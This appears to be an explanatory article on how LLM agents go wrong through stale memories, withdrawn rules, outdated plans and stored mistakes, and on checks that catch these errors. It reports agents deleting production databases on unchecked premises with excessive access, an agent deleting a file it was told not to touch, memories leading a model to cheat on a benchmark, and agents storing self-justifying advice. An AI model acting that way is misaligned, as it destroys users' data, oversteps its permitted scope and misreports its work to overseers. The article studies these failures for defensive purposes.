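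Each scenario has three queries. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user "rides every day". The third is an ordinary request whose right answer depends on the change. A model judge scored the replies and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

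| System and type of change | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMEM, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMEM, related fact | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the models tested in spring 2026, at 55.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Newer models may do better. When asked whether the old fact still held, Gemini usually answered correctly that it did not, but it often relied on that fact when a user assumed it was still true. An agent that correctly answers questions about its memory may therefore still act on outdated information.

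Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved, though a cautious assistant might ask whether they had.

Searching memory more thoroughly would not have fixed most failures. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. LightMem often found the old memory that new evidence affected, but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

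CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision when new information arrives. It looks for memories that the change might affect, including those about related topics, and marks each as current, stale, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The model improved most at rejecting false assumptions and least on ordinary requests, where it still scored well below Gemini with no memory system. The shop's agent could mark the office address "unknown" when the customer mentions her retirement, then ask her for an address before the next delivery.

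### Withdrawn memories that come back

Many memory systems keep a withdrawn fact and mark it invalid. This is useful because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale memory can still be a valid historical record. If the shop let its agent refund up to $150 without a supervisor in January and lowered the limit to $100 in March, an auditor reviewing a January refund needs the old limit, but the agent must apply the new one when handling a $120 refund in March.

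In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether marking a rule invalid stops it from reaching the agent. They loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn rule and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and had nine models choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The nine scenarios included exporting personal data and deleting backups.

When a rule change arrived as plain text, Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 never recorded that the old rule had ended. Graphiti recorded it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep returned withdrawn rules without their status, so an application could not filter them out.

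Shen and colleagues also wrote the rules directly into the systems, with the old rule already marked invalid. Graphiti still returned the old rule by default, and Mem0 returned it after they switched off its default filter. Both systems ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. The models received the text of both rules without dates or status, and chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. GPT-5.5 did so in 33.3% of its trials.

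A model cannot be expected to work out which of two undated rules is in force. Telling it to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%. Having a second model review the chosen action lowered it to 18.1%, even though that model had information on which rules had been withdrawn. Filtering out the rules marked as withdrawn before the agent read them lowered it to zero. This filter requires only one condition in the search, provided that the memory system records withdrawals and makes that status available.

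If nothing marks a fact as out of date, software can look for facts that contradict each other and withhold the older one. An early guard by Shen and colleagues judged age by the order of search results when it had no dates. Search results are ordered by relevance, not age, so on one system the guard withheld the current rule and raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both facts and reports the conflict if it can't tell which is older. On Zep it still caught only four of 14 withdrawn records, and on several systems it withheld some current ones.

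Keeping memory correct and controlling what reaches the model are separate jobs. *Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026) tested each with Mem0 and Qwen2.5-7B. A query counted as a success only if the stored facts were right, only suitable ones reached the model, and the answer was correct. Mem0 had no successes, either alone or with a filter on what reached the model. Controlling what was written to memory succeeded on 41.7% of queries without the filter and 66.7% with it. However, the controlled writer received trustworthy labels showing which fact had changed, which a deployed agent would not have.

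### New facts, old plans

A plan can be out of date even when every fact in memory is current. Suppose the customer had written at 9 a.m. One agent reads version 3 of the courier's record, "in transit", and stores the plan "refund $120". The parcel is delivered at 10 a.m., which creates version 4. At noon, a second agent loads the latest plan and the latest delivery status. Both are the newest versions, but the plan was based on version 3, so if the agent follows it, it refunds the customer for a parcel that has arrived.

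*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) distinguishes two tests, both applied to every input that matters to an action. The agent's observations are current if the version it now holds of each input matches the current version at the source. The plan's derivation is current if the plan was made using those same current versions. In the refund example, the agent holds version 4, which is current, but the plan used version 3, so the memory passes and the plan fails. Refreshing the memory would not fix this, because the plan would still be based on version 3.

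The second test needs a record of what the plan was based on. Their system, PlanFence, keeps one and uses it as follows:

1. When an agent stores a plan, application code attaches the identifiers of the records that the agent used.
2. Before a protected action, such as a payment, PlanFence follows those links back to the inputs that the developer has declared relevant.
3. It requests the current version of each input from the system that owns it.
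4. If *F*, *C* and *H* agree, the action goes ahead. If they differ, the agent plans again from the current values and PlanFence repeats the check. A second mismatch, or a missing record, blocks the action.

In 30 trial workflows without such a check, 28 plans were still based on the original requirement after it had changed. In 15 of those, the acting agent had the new requirement and still took the wrong action. S-Bus, an existing checker that compares the versions an agent has read with the current ones, caught none of 30 changes after one agent handed a plan to another. The second agent had never read the old version, so S-Bus had nothing to compare. It caught all 30 when given the versions the plan was based on.

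PlanFence completed all 30 tasks in a live test with five agents, while a system that only refreshed memory acted on the old plan every time. The comparison favors PlanFence, because the other system refreshed memory after the agent had chosen its action. When the agent refreshed memory before choosing, it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks, but none of the 28 finished correctly because a later agent was still using old data and undid the change. PlanFence also passed the checked inputs to that later agent.

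On simulated mobile networks, the check added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action and was faster than the check only when inputs changed about once per action or less.

PlanFence compares versions, so it is imprecise in the same way as the version guard. If the courier corrected a spelling mistake in the address, the agent would have to plan again. This is a minor delay unless the inputs keep changing. When two relevant updates arrived per second and planning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. It also covers only declared inputs. If the refund plan relied on a supervisor's approval that nobody had linked to it, PlanFence would not detect that the approval had been withdrawn. A change can also arrive between the last reply from a source and the payment,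 so the TOCTOU problem remains, though over a shorter interval.

### Repairing memory or reading the source again

When a source changes, an agent can use the same links to repair its memory by recomputing the facts and summaries that came from that source. It could also store no such facts or summaries and reread the source for each task. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared the two approaches on public intensive-care records. Two models with about 7 billion parameters had to list a patient's medications after a document had been withdrawn or replaced.

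Repairing only the affected items used between a tenth and a fifth of the tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) needed to rebuild the whole memory. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the memory and reading it at each use. With those included, memory with repair cost 3.5 to 4.3 times as much as rereading the current documents, on short records from 20 patients that Chu had held back for testing.

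Memory did better on long records. When Chu padded each record to about 10,000 tokens with documents the task didn't need, memory became cheaper on average after 2 to 14 uses. Part of the saving came from summaries that were cut off at a length limit and lost content. Rereading only the relevant documents was cheapest at every length, and on the longest records it cost about 5% as much as reading everything.

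The accuracy results were less clear. No method listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts, but every method had removed the withdrawn document and anything derived from it, so this mainly confirms that the software worked. When a dose changed, both models reported the new dose for all 13 patients after reading the documents again, and for eight or nine after a repair or a rebuild. The new dose was in the prompt every time they missed it. Agents that read the documents again left out other drugs more often. None of the four main tests in a follow-up experiment was statistically significant.

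These results come from small models and few patients, and the costs exclude waiting time. But the refund agent's records are also short. An order, its ledger entries and a delivery status might come to a few hundred tokens, so it is practical for the agent to reread all three before every payment. No live record shows whether a customer's remark from last year about where to leave her parcels still holds, so the agent has to ask her.

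## Errors in plans and working notes

An agent's plan can be wrong even when every source it used is current, because part of the plan may have no source. Language models fill gaps with likely answers. In a plan or a progress note, a guess looks the same as something the agent read in a database, and later steps rely on both equally.

### How a guess becomes a premise

After the refund agent reads the midnight "in transit" status, its notes over the next few steps might look like this:

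| Step | Working note | New evidence about the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tracking shows in transit, so the parcel has probably not arrived" | The midnight copy |
| 2 | "Parcel not delivered, refund due" | None |
| 3 | "Non-delivery established, now check the approval" | None |
| 4 | "All conditions met, refund $120" | None |

The first note is a fair inference. The second drops the word "probably", and in the third the agent records its guess as something it established. Each note follows from the one before, so no single step looks like a mistake. Someone who read only the fourth note could not tell which conditions the agent had checked.

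*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false assumption" for cases where an agent treats a pattern from earlier experience as true without checking that it holds in the present task. In one recorded run, an agent looking for the total number of reviews on a shop's website opened a report that lists reviews by product, read "126 records found" and gave 126 as the total.

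That guess spoiled one answer, but an early guess can misdirect most of a task. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to answer a question with six links, each dependent on the one before. On its fifth turn, the agent decided that the company in the question was Coca-Cola, which put the next link in Atlanta. The right company was Bumble Bee Seafoods, in San Diego. The agent then spent more than 30 turns looking for a song that mentioned Coca-Cola and was about food made with insects. No such song exists, and the agent gave up on turn 47. By then the guess was one paragraph among 42 sets of search results, and nothing marked it as the premise behind all the later searches.

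A second agent, which kept a short list of confirmed facts, answered the same question correctly, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its success to the list. But the first company on that list was already the right one, so the comparison does not show that a list helps an agent recover from a wrong guess.

### A plan that names its evidence

The refund agent's original plan was "Parcel missing, approval on file, refund $120", which makes three claims without giving a source for any. A better plan gives each step's precondition, evidence so far and expected result.

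| Step | Precondition | Evidence so far | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out the amount | All ledger entries for order 5512 are available | Order lookup shows $120; ledger not read | The charge minus any credit |
| 2. Confirm that the parcel is missing | At least ten days have passed since dispatch | Dispatched 2 March, today is 14 March | The courier's live record shows no delivery |
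| 3. Get approval | The amount is above $100 | Unknown until step 1; the February note covers another order | A supervisor approves a refund on order 5512 |
| 4. Pay | Steps 1 to 3 gave the expected results | None yet | The ledger shows one refund of the right amount |
| 5. Tell the customer | The ledger shows the refund | None yet | The message matches the ledger |

At step 1 the agent finds the $40 credit, so the shop would owe at most $80 and step 3 is no longer needed. At step 2 it finds that the courier delivered the parcel at ten that morning. This differs from the expected result, so the agent stops and tells the customer to look on her doorstep. The original plan gave it no reason to make either check.

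In this format, the agent fills in the evidence column itself, so it can write "confirmed" without having confirmed anything. Ordinary code could expose made-up evidence by requiring each entry to point to a tool result in the history. It would not expose real but inadequate evidence, such as the midnight copy, so the plan has to name the source that would settle the question, as step 2 does with the courier's live record.

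Prisma, a tool for managing databases, already builds its steps this way, turning each planned change into a check, an action and a second check. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post promoting Prisma's own product, gives the example of adding a column for phone numbers. A query first confirms that the column is missing, a command adds it, and another query confirms that it exists. If the column is already there, the software skips the step. Both checks query the database directly, so an agent's mistaken belief about the column doesn't affect them.

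### Changing the notes on purpose

Zhu and colleagues tested what an agent does when its own notes are wrong. Their system, CORAL, gives the agent two extra tools. One writes to the agent's notes, which hold the plan and a list of "verified facts". The agent chooses which facts to list, so "verified" means only that the agent considered them confirmed. The other tool clears the conversation and restarts the agent from its instructions, the user's original request and the notes.

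The researchers took successful runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, then altered an entry in the notes by hand and observed whether the agent noticed.

| When they made the change | What the agent did | Evidence still in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Just after planning | Adopted the altered plan and followed it to the end | None gathered yet |
| Several steps after recording a fact | Often noticed, but not reliably | The search results behind the fact |
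| After a reset, to a fact recorded before it | Never recovered | None |

Zhu and colleagues describe the behaviour they observed qualitatively, without giving rates or the number of trials, so it is unclear how frequent "often" is. They altered a plan in the first case and facts in the other two, and an agent may question a changed plan less readily than a changed fact for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

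Still, the pattern suggests that an agent can detect an error in its notes only while it can reach the evidence. It can compare its notes with the conversation until a reset removes the conversation. Access to the evidence doesn't guarantee detection, since the agents missed some errors even when they still had the search results.

Zhu and colleagues call the errors after a reset undetectable in principle, but this is true only if the agent relies solely on its context. The web pages behind a fact usually still exist, so the agent could search for them again. CORAL's prompt discourages this by telling the agent, after a reset, to trust its notes and "continue forward without repeating completed work". This may be part of the reason no agent recovered. Zhu and colleagues propose storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact, so that the agent can fetch the evidence again.

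The refund agent can therefore keep some notes without their evidence more safely than others. If it clears the conversation after noting "parcel not delivered", it can read the courier's record again. But if it notes "supervisor agreed by phone" and nobody logged the call, only the supervisor can confirm the agreement.

### When a summary replaces the history

Most agents have no reset tool, but many lose their history in a similar way through compaction, which summarises a long history to save space. The summary may omit the details that showed how far to trust a statement.

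| In the refund agent's history | In the summary | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| "In transit, last scan 9 March", from a midnight copy | "Parcel in transit" | The age of the status |
| "The parcel has probably not arrived" | "Parcel not delivered" | The sign that this was a guess |
| A supervisor's message: "Wait until I have phoned the depot" | Nothing | The instruction to wait |

An instruction to wait seems especially easy to lose when an agent summarizes its progress. The summary tends to list what the agent has done and found, so it can omit an instruction that has so far only prevented an action.

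CORAL restores the user's original request in full after every reset, so any condition in that request survives, but a condition that someone adds partway through the task survives only if the agent wrote it down. Application code could preserve these later conditions by storing them word for word and adding them back after each compaction.

An agent may not follow an instruction even when it is in the context. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told early on not to modify sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. They call this catastrophic forgetting and distinguish it from a memory limitation, where the information has dropped out of the context or out of a summary. The two categories overlap, because their longer definition of forgetting also includes constraints that have left the context. Still, someone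 investigating a broken rule should first check whether the rule was in the agent's context at the time. If it was, a better summary would not have helped. An action gate could have blocked the deletion in either case.

Neither study measures how often compaction drops a constraint, but Zhu and colleagues measure what an agent gains by clearing its history. With CORAL's tools, the small model Qwen3-8B read 314,000 tokens per task instead of 1,078,000 and answered about as many GAIA questions correctly (20.4% versus 19.4%). Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 questions from BrowseComp, a harder web research benchmark. These agents also had the note-taking tool, so the resets may not account for all of these gains.

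Failed runs contained about twice as many resets as successful ones. Zhu and colleagues think agents reset more when a task is going badly, rather than that resets cause failure. Consistent with this, their prompt tells the agent to reset after reaching a dead end. After training on examples, Qwen3-8B reset 0.21 times per task, down from 4.3, and answered 41.6% of the questions correctly. It still wrote to its notes about four times per task. That balance seems sensible, since a reset discards evidence that writing a note leaves in place.

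### How errors build up over a long task

Longer tasks have more points where a false note can enter and more later steps that can depend on it. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can never repair a mistake, it completes *n* independent steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time.

The steps in a real task depend on one another. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent builds an early table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. The resulting totals are all too high, but they agree with one another, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Wang and colleagues call this history error accumulation. If the agent also saves one of those totals to memory, the error can carry over into later tasks.

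To measure the effect of length, Wang and colleagues took short tasks and made them longer, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length in all four settings. That length was very short for web tasks, while the operating system and database tasks held up for longer. The robot tasks show the steepest decline:

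| Length of robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

This drop is much faster than the formula predicts. If GPT-5-mini had an independent 92.6% chance of completing each part of a task, its success rate would fall to 41% after about 12 parts. On the robot tasks, success fell to 41% with only a small increase in length.

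But accumulated errors in the history cannot explain the robot results, because the model wrote the whole plan before software carried out any of it. The figures show that long plans are hard to write, even before any tool has returned a wrong result. For the web and operating system tasks, Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the later decline look steeper than it was. Both models are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may fail only on longer tasks.

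Wang and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Planning errors, misread instructions, changes in the environment and accumulated errors, which all arose while the agent was carrying out the task, made up 72.5% of the failures. The other 27.5% came from false assumptions, forgetting and memory limits. Unchecked assumptions may still matter a good deal, because the types overlap and a planning error may begin with a false assumption. The sorting is moderately reliable. On 40 failed runs, the model agreed closely with a human expert (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two human experts agreed less closely with each other (0.61).

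A mistake in the history might also make the model worse at judging its next step. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, looked for signs of this inside Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, and tested them on the same step after a correct history and after one with mistakes. The probes that read the model's hidden states, its internal representation of the text so far, did much worse after the history with mistakes.

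In a harder test, every history contained a mistake, and the next step either continued it or repaired it. The hidden-state probes performed at or below chance and tended to rate the steps that continued the mistake as more correct than the repairs. Kim and colleagues conclude that these signals measure how well a step fits the history, which matches correctness only when the history is right. Probes that used the model's attention (which earlier parts of the text it was drawing on) still rated the repairs higher.

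For the refund agent, paying fits with notes that record the parcel as missing, while checking the courier's record again does not. This could help explain why asking an agent whether its plan still makes sense is a weak check. But Kim and colleagues tested probes on only one small model and did not measure whether it chose worse actions. Rewritten histories did lower agents' performance in Pakhomov and colleagues' study, but there the software had put the false statements into the record.

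### Two deleted databases

In two incidents in 2026, an agent acted on a false premise it had not checked and deleted data. Both incidents also involved two other faults: the agent had more access than the task needed, and the owner could not easily undo the deletion.

In the first incident, which the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April, a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the event in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and,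 with a single command, deleted the volume, which held the live data.

The second incident took place on 28 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran a Prisma command that needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy in which Prisma can replay earlier changes, but supplied the address of the live database instead. The command dropped all 22 tables. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because the data there is supposed to be disposable.

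| | PocketOS, April | Personal project, July |
|---|---|---|
| False premise behind the action | Deleting this volume affects only staging | Prisma can safely use this database as its scratch copy |
| Excessive access | A token for the whole hosting account | Direct access to the live database |
| Recovery | No undo for the command; Railway later restored the data | Partial backups; the developer rebuilt some content |

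Each fault needs a different remedy. A narrower token would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but the agent's plan would still have rested on the false assumption that the volume was safe to delete. A delay before deletion would have let someone reverse it. Only checking which environment used the volume would have corrected the assumption.

The two companies' accounts of the access and the backups conflict. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice clear. Abdelwahab also said that Railway kept backups at another site and that the deletion had only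 made the customer's backups look unavailable. Both writers had an interest in where the blame fell. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS had its data back two days later, which supports Railway's account of the backups. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, as the dashboard already had.

The evidence for the July case is weaker, because all the accounts go back to one developer's Reddit post. One of them, Antipov's (2026) Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, adds that two tables could not even be recreated empty, because the project's outdated change history did not include them.

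It is harder to establish what either agent believed than what it did. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but the agent wrote it after the damage was known, in reply to a question that called for a reason. The agent also quoted the rules in its instructions and listed the ones it had broken, but a model can produce such a list by comparing the command with the rules, whether or not it made any guess about staging at the time. The command and the lost data show that the deletion was not limited to staging, but they don't establish whether the agent had ever assumed it would be.

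In the July case, the agent stopped, told the developer that it had destroyed the database and took the blame. Antipov writes that it mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command is equally consistent with the agent knowing that the address was the live database but not that Prisma would wipe it. Comparing the address with a list of live databases would have corrected the first mistake, while correcting the second would have required reading Prisma's documentation.

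## Memories that repeat an agent's own mistakes

An error in an agent's working notes usually lasts only as long as the task. But if the agent saves the task as an example for later, the error can return whenever a similar request comes in. This can happen without an attacker planting anything, and the stored information may have been false from the start.

### Learning from stored cases

Many agents improve with practice even though the underlying model never changes. After each task, the agent saves the request and what it did. When a new request arrives, software turns it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), finds the stored requests with the closest embeddings, and adds those requests, with what the agent did, to the prompt as examples.

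The agent then tends to imitate the examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following: the more a new request resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. That is useful if the stored case is right and fits the new one. The refund agent could go wrong in two ways:

| Failure | Stored case | What is true of order 5512 | Result |
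|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a wrong case | Order 4390: the agent refunded the full $120 and overlooked a $40 credit | It also has a $40 credit | The agent refunds $120 instead of $80 |
| Applying a correct case where it does not fit | Order 4402: the courier had already confirmed the loss, so the agent paid without checking | The courier delivered the parcel at ten | The agent pays without checking |

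The agent handled order 4402 correctly, so checking that order for errors would not stop the agent from misapplying it later. The search ranks the old case highly because both customers wrote "My parcel never came", but it does not compare the courier's records, which contain the important difference.

An agent can also record a broader rule than the original case supports. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent turns a user's remark, "go ahead, no need to check with me", into a note not to ask for confirmation before taking actions. Even if a note keeps the original scope, the agent may infer a broader rule when it reads the note later. Recent models have this problem too. Such memories led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take unsafe actions and Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on a benchmark.

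Putting the memory in a less prominent place doesn't seem to help. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compared conflicting memories in the agent's main instructions with the same text placed below each web page the agent read. Both placements did the same damage, which built up over many steps.

### Which cases to keep

Xiong and colleagues tested four storage policies on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans short stretches of driving, and one identifies network attacks from traffic data. Each began with 100 to 180 cases. The table shows the agents' success rates.

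| Policy | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory, nothing added | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Store everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Automatic filter | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict filter | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents, and the strict filter was the best. But the filter, which stood in for a human reviewer, compared each output with the known answer or, for driving, the recorded route, and a deployed agent has neither.

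The automatic filter, which relies on a language model's judgement, better reflects what a deployed agent could do. It nearly doubled the fixed memory's accuracy on medical records, did worse than the fixed memory on driving, and got only about five more answers right out of 1,200 on network attacks.

On medical records, this filter accepted a case whenever the agent signaled that it had finished. It added about 1,780 cases to memory, but the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 tasks correctly, so more than half of the added cases must have been wrong. The filter may have helped by excluding runs that never reached an answer.

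To test whether wrong cases were hurting performance, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same driving examples but replaced the stored plans with correct ones. Results improved immediately. Under the two looser policies, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over the run. In another test, they added random errors to the initial cases and stored nothing new, and success fell sharply within 500 tasks.

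They also tried deleting a case after the agent had used it several times, if the tasks it had served as an example for went badly on average. This can remove a correct case that keeps misleading the agent. With the strict evaluator, accuracy rose from 38.89% to 42.65% on medical records and from 63.33% to 67.67% on network attacks. With the automatic evaluator, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, because inaccurate evaluations also cause good cases to be deleted.

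The shop could approximate the strict filter by having the agent wait two weeks after a refund before adding the case to its memory. By then, the courier's record and the payment ledger will often show whether the parcel was lost and what the shop owed.

### Faulty rules that come back

Many agents also store rules that they infer from their cases. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a faulty rule can return after someone deletes it. For the refund agent, the cycle might run as follows:

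1. The agent infers the rule "If a parcel is ten days late, refund the full charge."
2. It follows the rule on 30 orders and overlooks any credits.
3. It stores the 30 cases as successes, because every payment went through.
4. A supervisor notices the rule and deletes it.
5. The agent reviews its successful cases for lessons and infers the same rule again.

Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the rule leaves the 30 cases and any other rules the agent has inferred from them in place, unless someone also traces and repairs them.

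Their analysis separates three probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the cases under review include one produced while a faulty rule was in the prompt. Let α be the probability that reviewing such cases yields a faulty rule, and η the probability that the agent then stores it. The probability that one review does all of this is

P = *q*αη.

If *q* is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, the probability is 18%. Removing the affected cases lowers *q*, and checking new rules lowers η. Deleting only the old rule leaves the affected cases available for review. The formula describes a single review, so it doesn't show that errors must accumulate over time.

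The proposed design, Anti-Persistence, stores raw cases and their outcomes. It never stores an inferred rule, so η is zero. For each new task, it retrieves up to five similar cases and either passes them directly to the model or has the model write guidance from them. The guidance can be a pattern of actions, a strategy, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The software chooses among these options by how well each worked on similar tasks, and discards the guidance afterwards.

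Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated, with three open-weight models. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rates on new tasks were:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Raw cases, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Raw cases only | 53.5% |
| Raw cases and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The two exceptions were both with Gemma 4. On household tasks, Reflexion, an older method in which agents store written reflections, scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence scored 97.3%. On science tasks, keeping both cases and rules scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

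A more direct comparison used the same kind of guidance and changed only whether the agent kept it. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

There is weaker evidence that reproduced errors cause the difference. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the success rate was lower on tasks where it was used than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But a rule may be flagged only because it is used in harder tasks. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules did little immediate harm compared with having no rules. The agent succeeded 20.0% of the time with wrong rules, 23.0% with none and 40.0% with correct ones.

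Checking the rules before storing them had mixed results too. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule, the success rate of an agent that stored only rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping benchmark. But adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Anti-Persistence also depends on knowing which cases succeeded. The benchmarks supply that information, but the refund agent would label all 30 overpayments as successes and could draw the same faulty guidance from them each time.

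### From a wrong record to a wrong answer

A false record is hard to spot later because it looks like evidence. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations containing text and images. They chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly, changed one record that each answer relied on, and tracked the change through later updates. For comparison, they ran each case with an edit that only reordered the record's sentences.

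| | Wrong value (133 cases) | Missing fact (130 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Error still in memory at the end | 80% | 65% |
| Assistant retrieved the altered record | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after the harmless edit | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong answers that quoted the altered record | 97% | 62% |

Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 35 to 53. Requiring the assistant to cite a source would have caught few of these errors, because nearly every wrong answer cited the altered record and reported its contents accurately.

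Wrong values in memory raised failures by 68 points when nothing else there supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record or image did. Apart from its own note, the refund agent would have no record of the unlogged phone call.

The assistant was also poor at finding these errors itself. Without being told that an answer was wrong, it detected no error in two thirds of the cases with a wrong value. When told, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record seemed to support the answer.

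MemDoctor's repair method works backward from the answer. It looks for each needed fact in the records the assistant retrieved, then in the rest of memory, then in earlier versions of the records. If the assistant wrote the record wrongly in the first place, the method rewrites it from the original conversation, provided the system has kept it. On 1,711 ordinary questions, the method corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong, raising a small model's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%.

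### Checks before storage

An admission check tests information before it enters memory, when the source is usually still available. Some checks mainly ask whether the information is worth keeping. In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score each candidate memory *m* as

S(*m*) = *w*₁U + *w*₂C + *w*₃N + *w*₄R + *w*₅T,

where U is expected usefulness, C is support in the conversation, N is novelty, R is recency and T reflects the type of information. A stated preference, for example, gets a higher T than a passing mood. The system learns the weights from labelled examples and stores a candidate if its score reaches a threshold.

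It kept 97.2% of the memories that the benchmark marked as worth keeping, but these made up only 41.7% of what it stored. The type of information mattered most. Removing it lowered F1, which combines those two figures, from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing support in the conversation lowered F1 only to 0.568.

The support score is a weak test of truth because it measures word overlap. "Order 5512 was charged $102" shares four of its five words with "Order 5512 was charged $120". The total is also a sum, so high scores for usefulness and novelty can offset a false memory's low support score.

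*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests more directly whether a source supports a fact. It has a model rate the support from 0 to 1 five times and stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li planted altered facts so that half of the candidates were wrong.

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) check lessons drawn from whole tasks to catch cases where an agent justifies its own mistake and stores the justification as advice. In their example, the rules forbid paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. After the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

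To prevent this, two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, and the agent stores a lesson only if the first two models both approve it. They see the task's rules and the tools' responses, but not the correct answers.

| Check | Wrong before the check | Wrong among those stored | Correct ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyGate, invented documents | 50% | 1.2% | 0% |
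| ConsistencyGate, long conversations | 50% | 34.1% | 42% |
| ConsistencyGate, shorter conversations | 50% | 36.7% | 7% |
| One reviewer of lessons | 20% | 8–10% | 10–12% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 20% | 3.5% | 18% |

The methods were tested on different material, so the rows can't be used to rank them. On the shorter conversations, ConsistencyGate stopped only about 19 of 41 wrong facts, calculated from the percentages. Its tests on conversations were also easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts in memory, so the gate could find a contradiction. The first time the refund agent misreads an order, its memory may hold nothing that contradicts the mistake.

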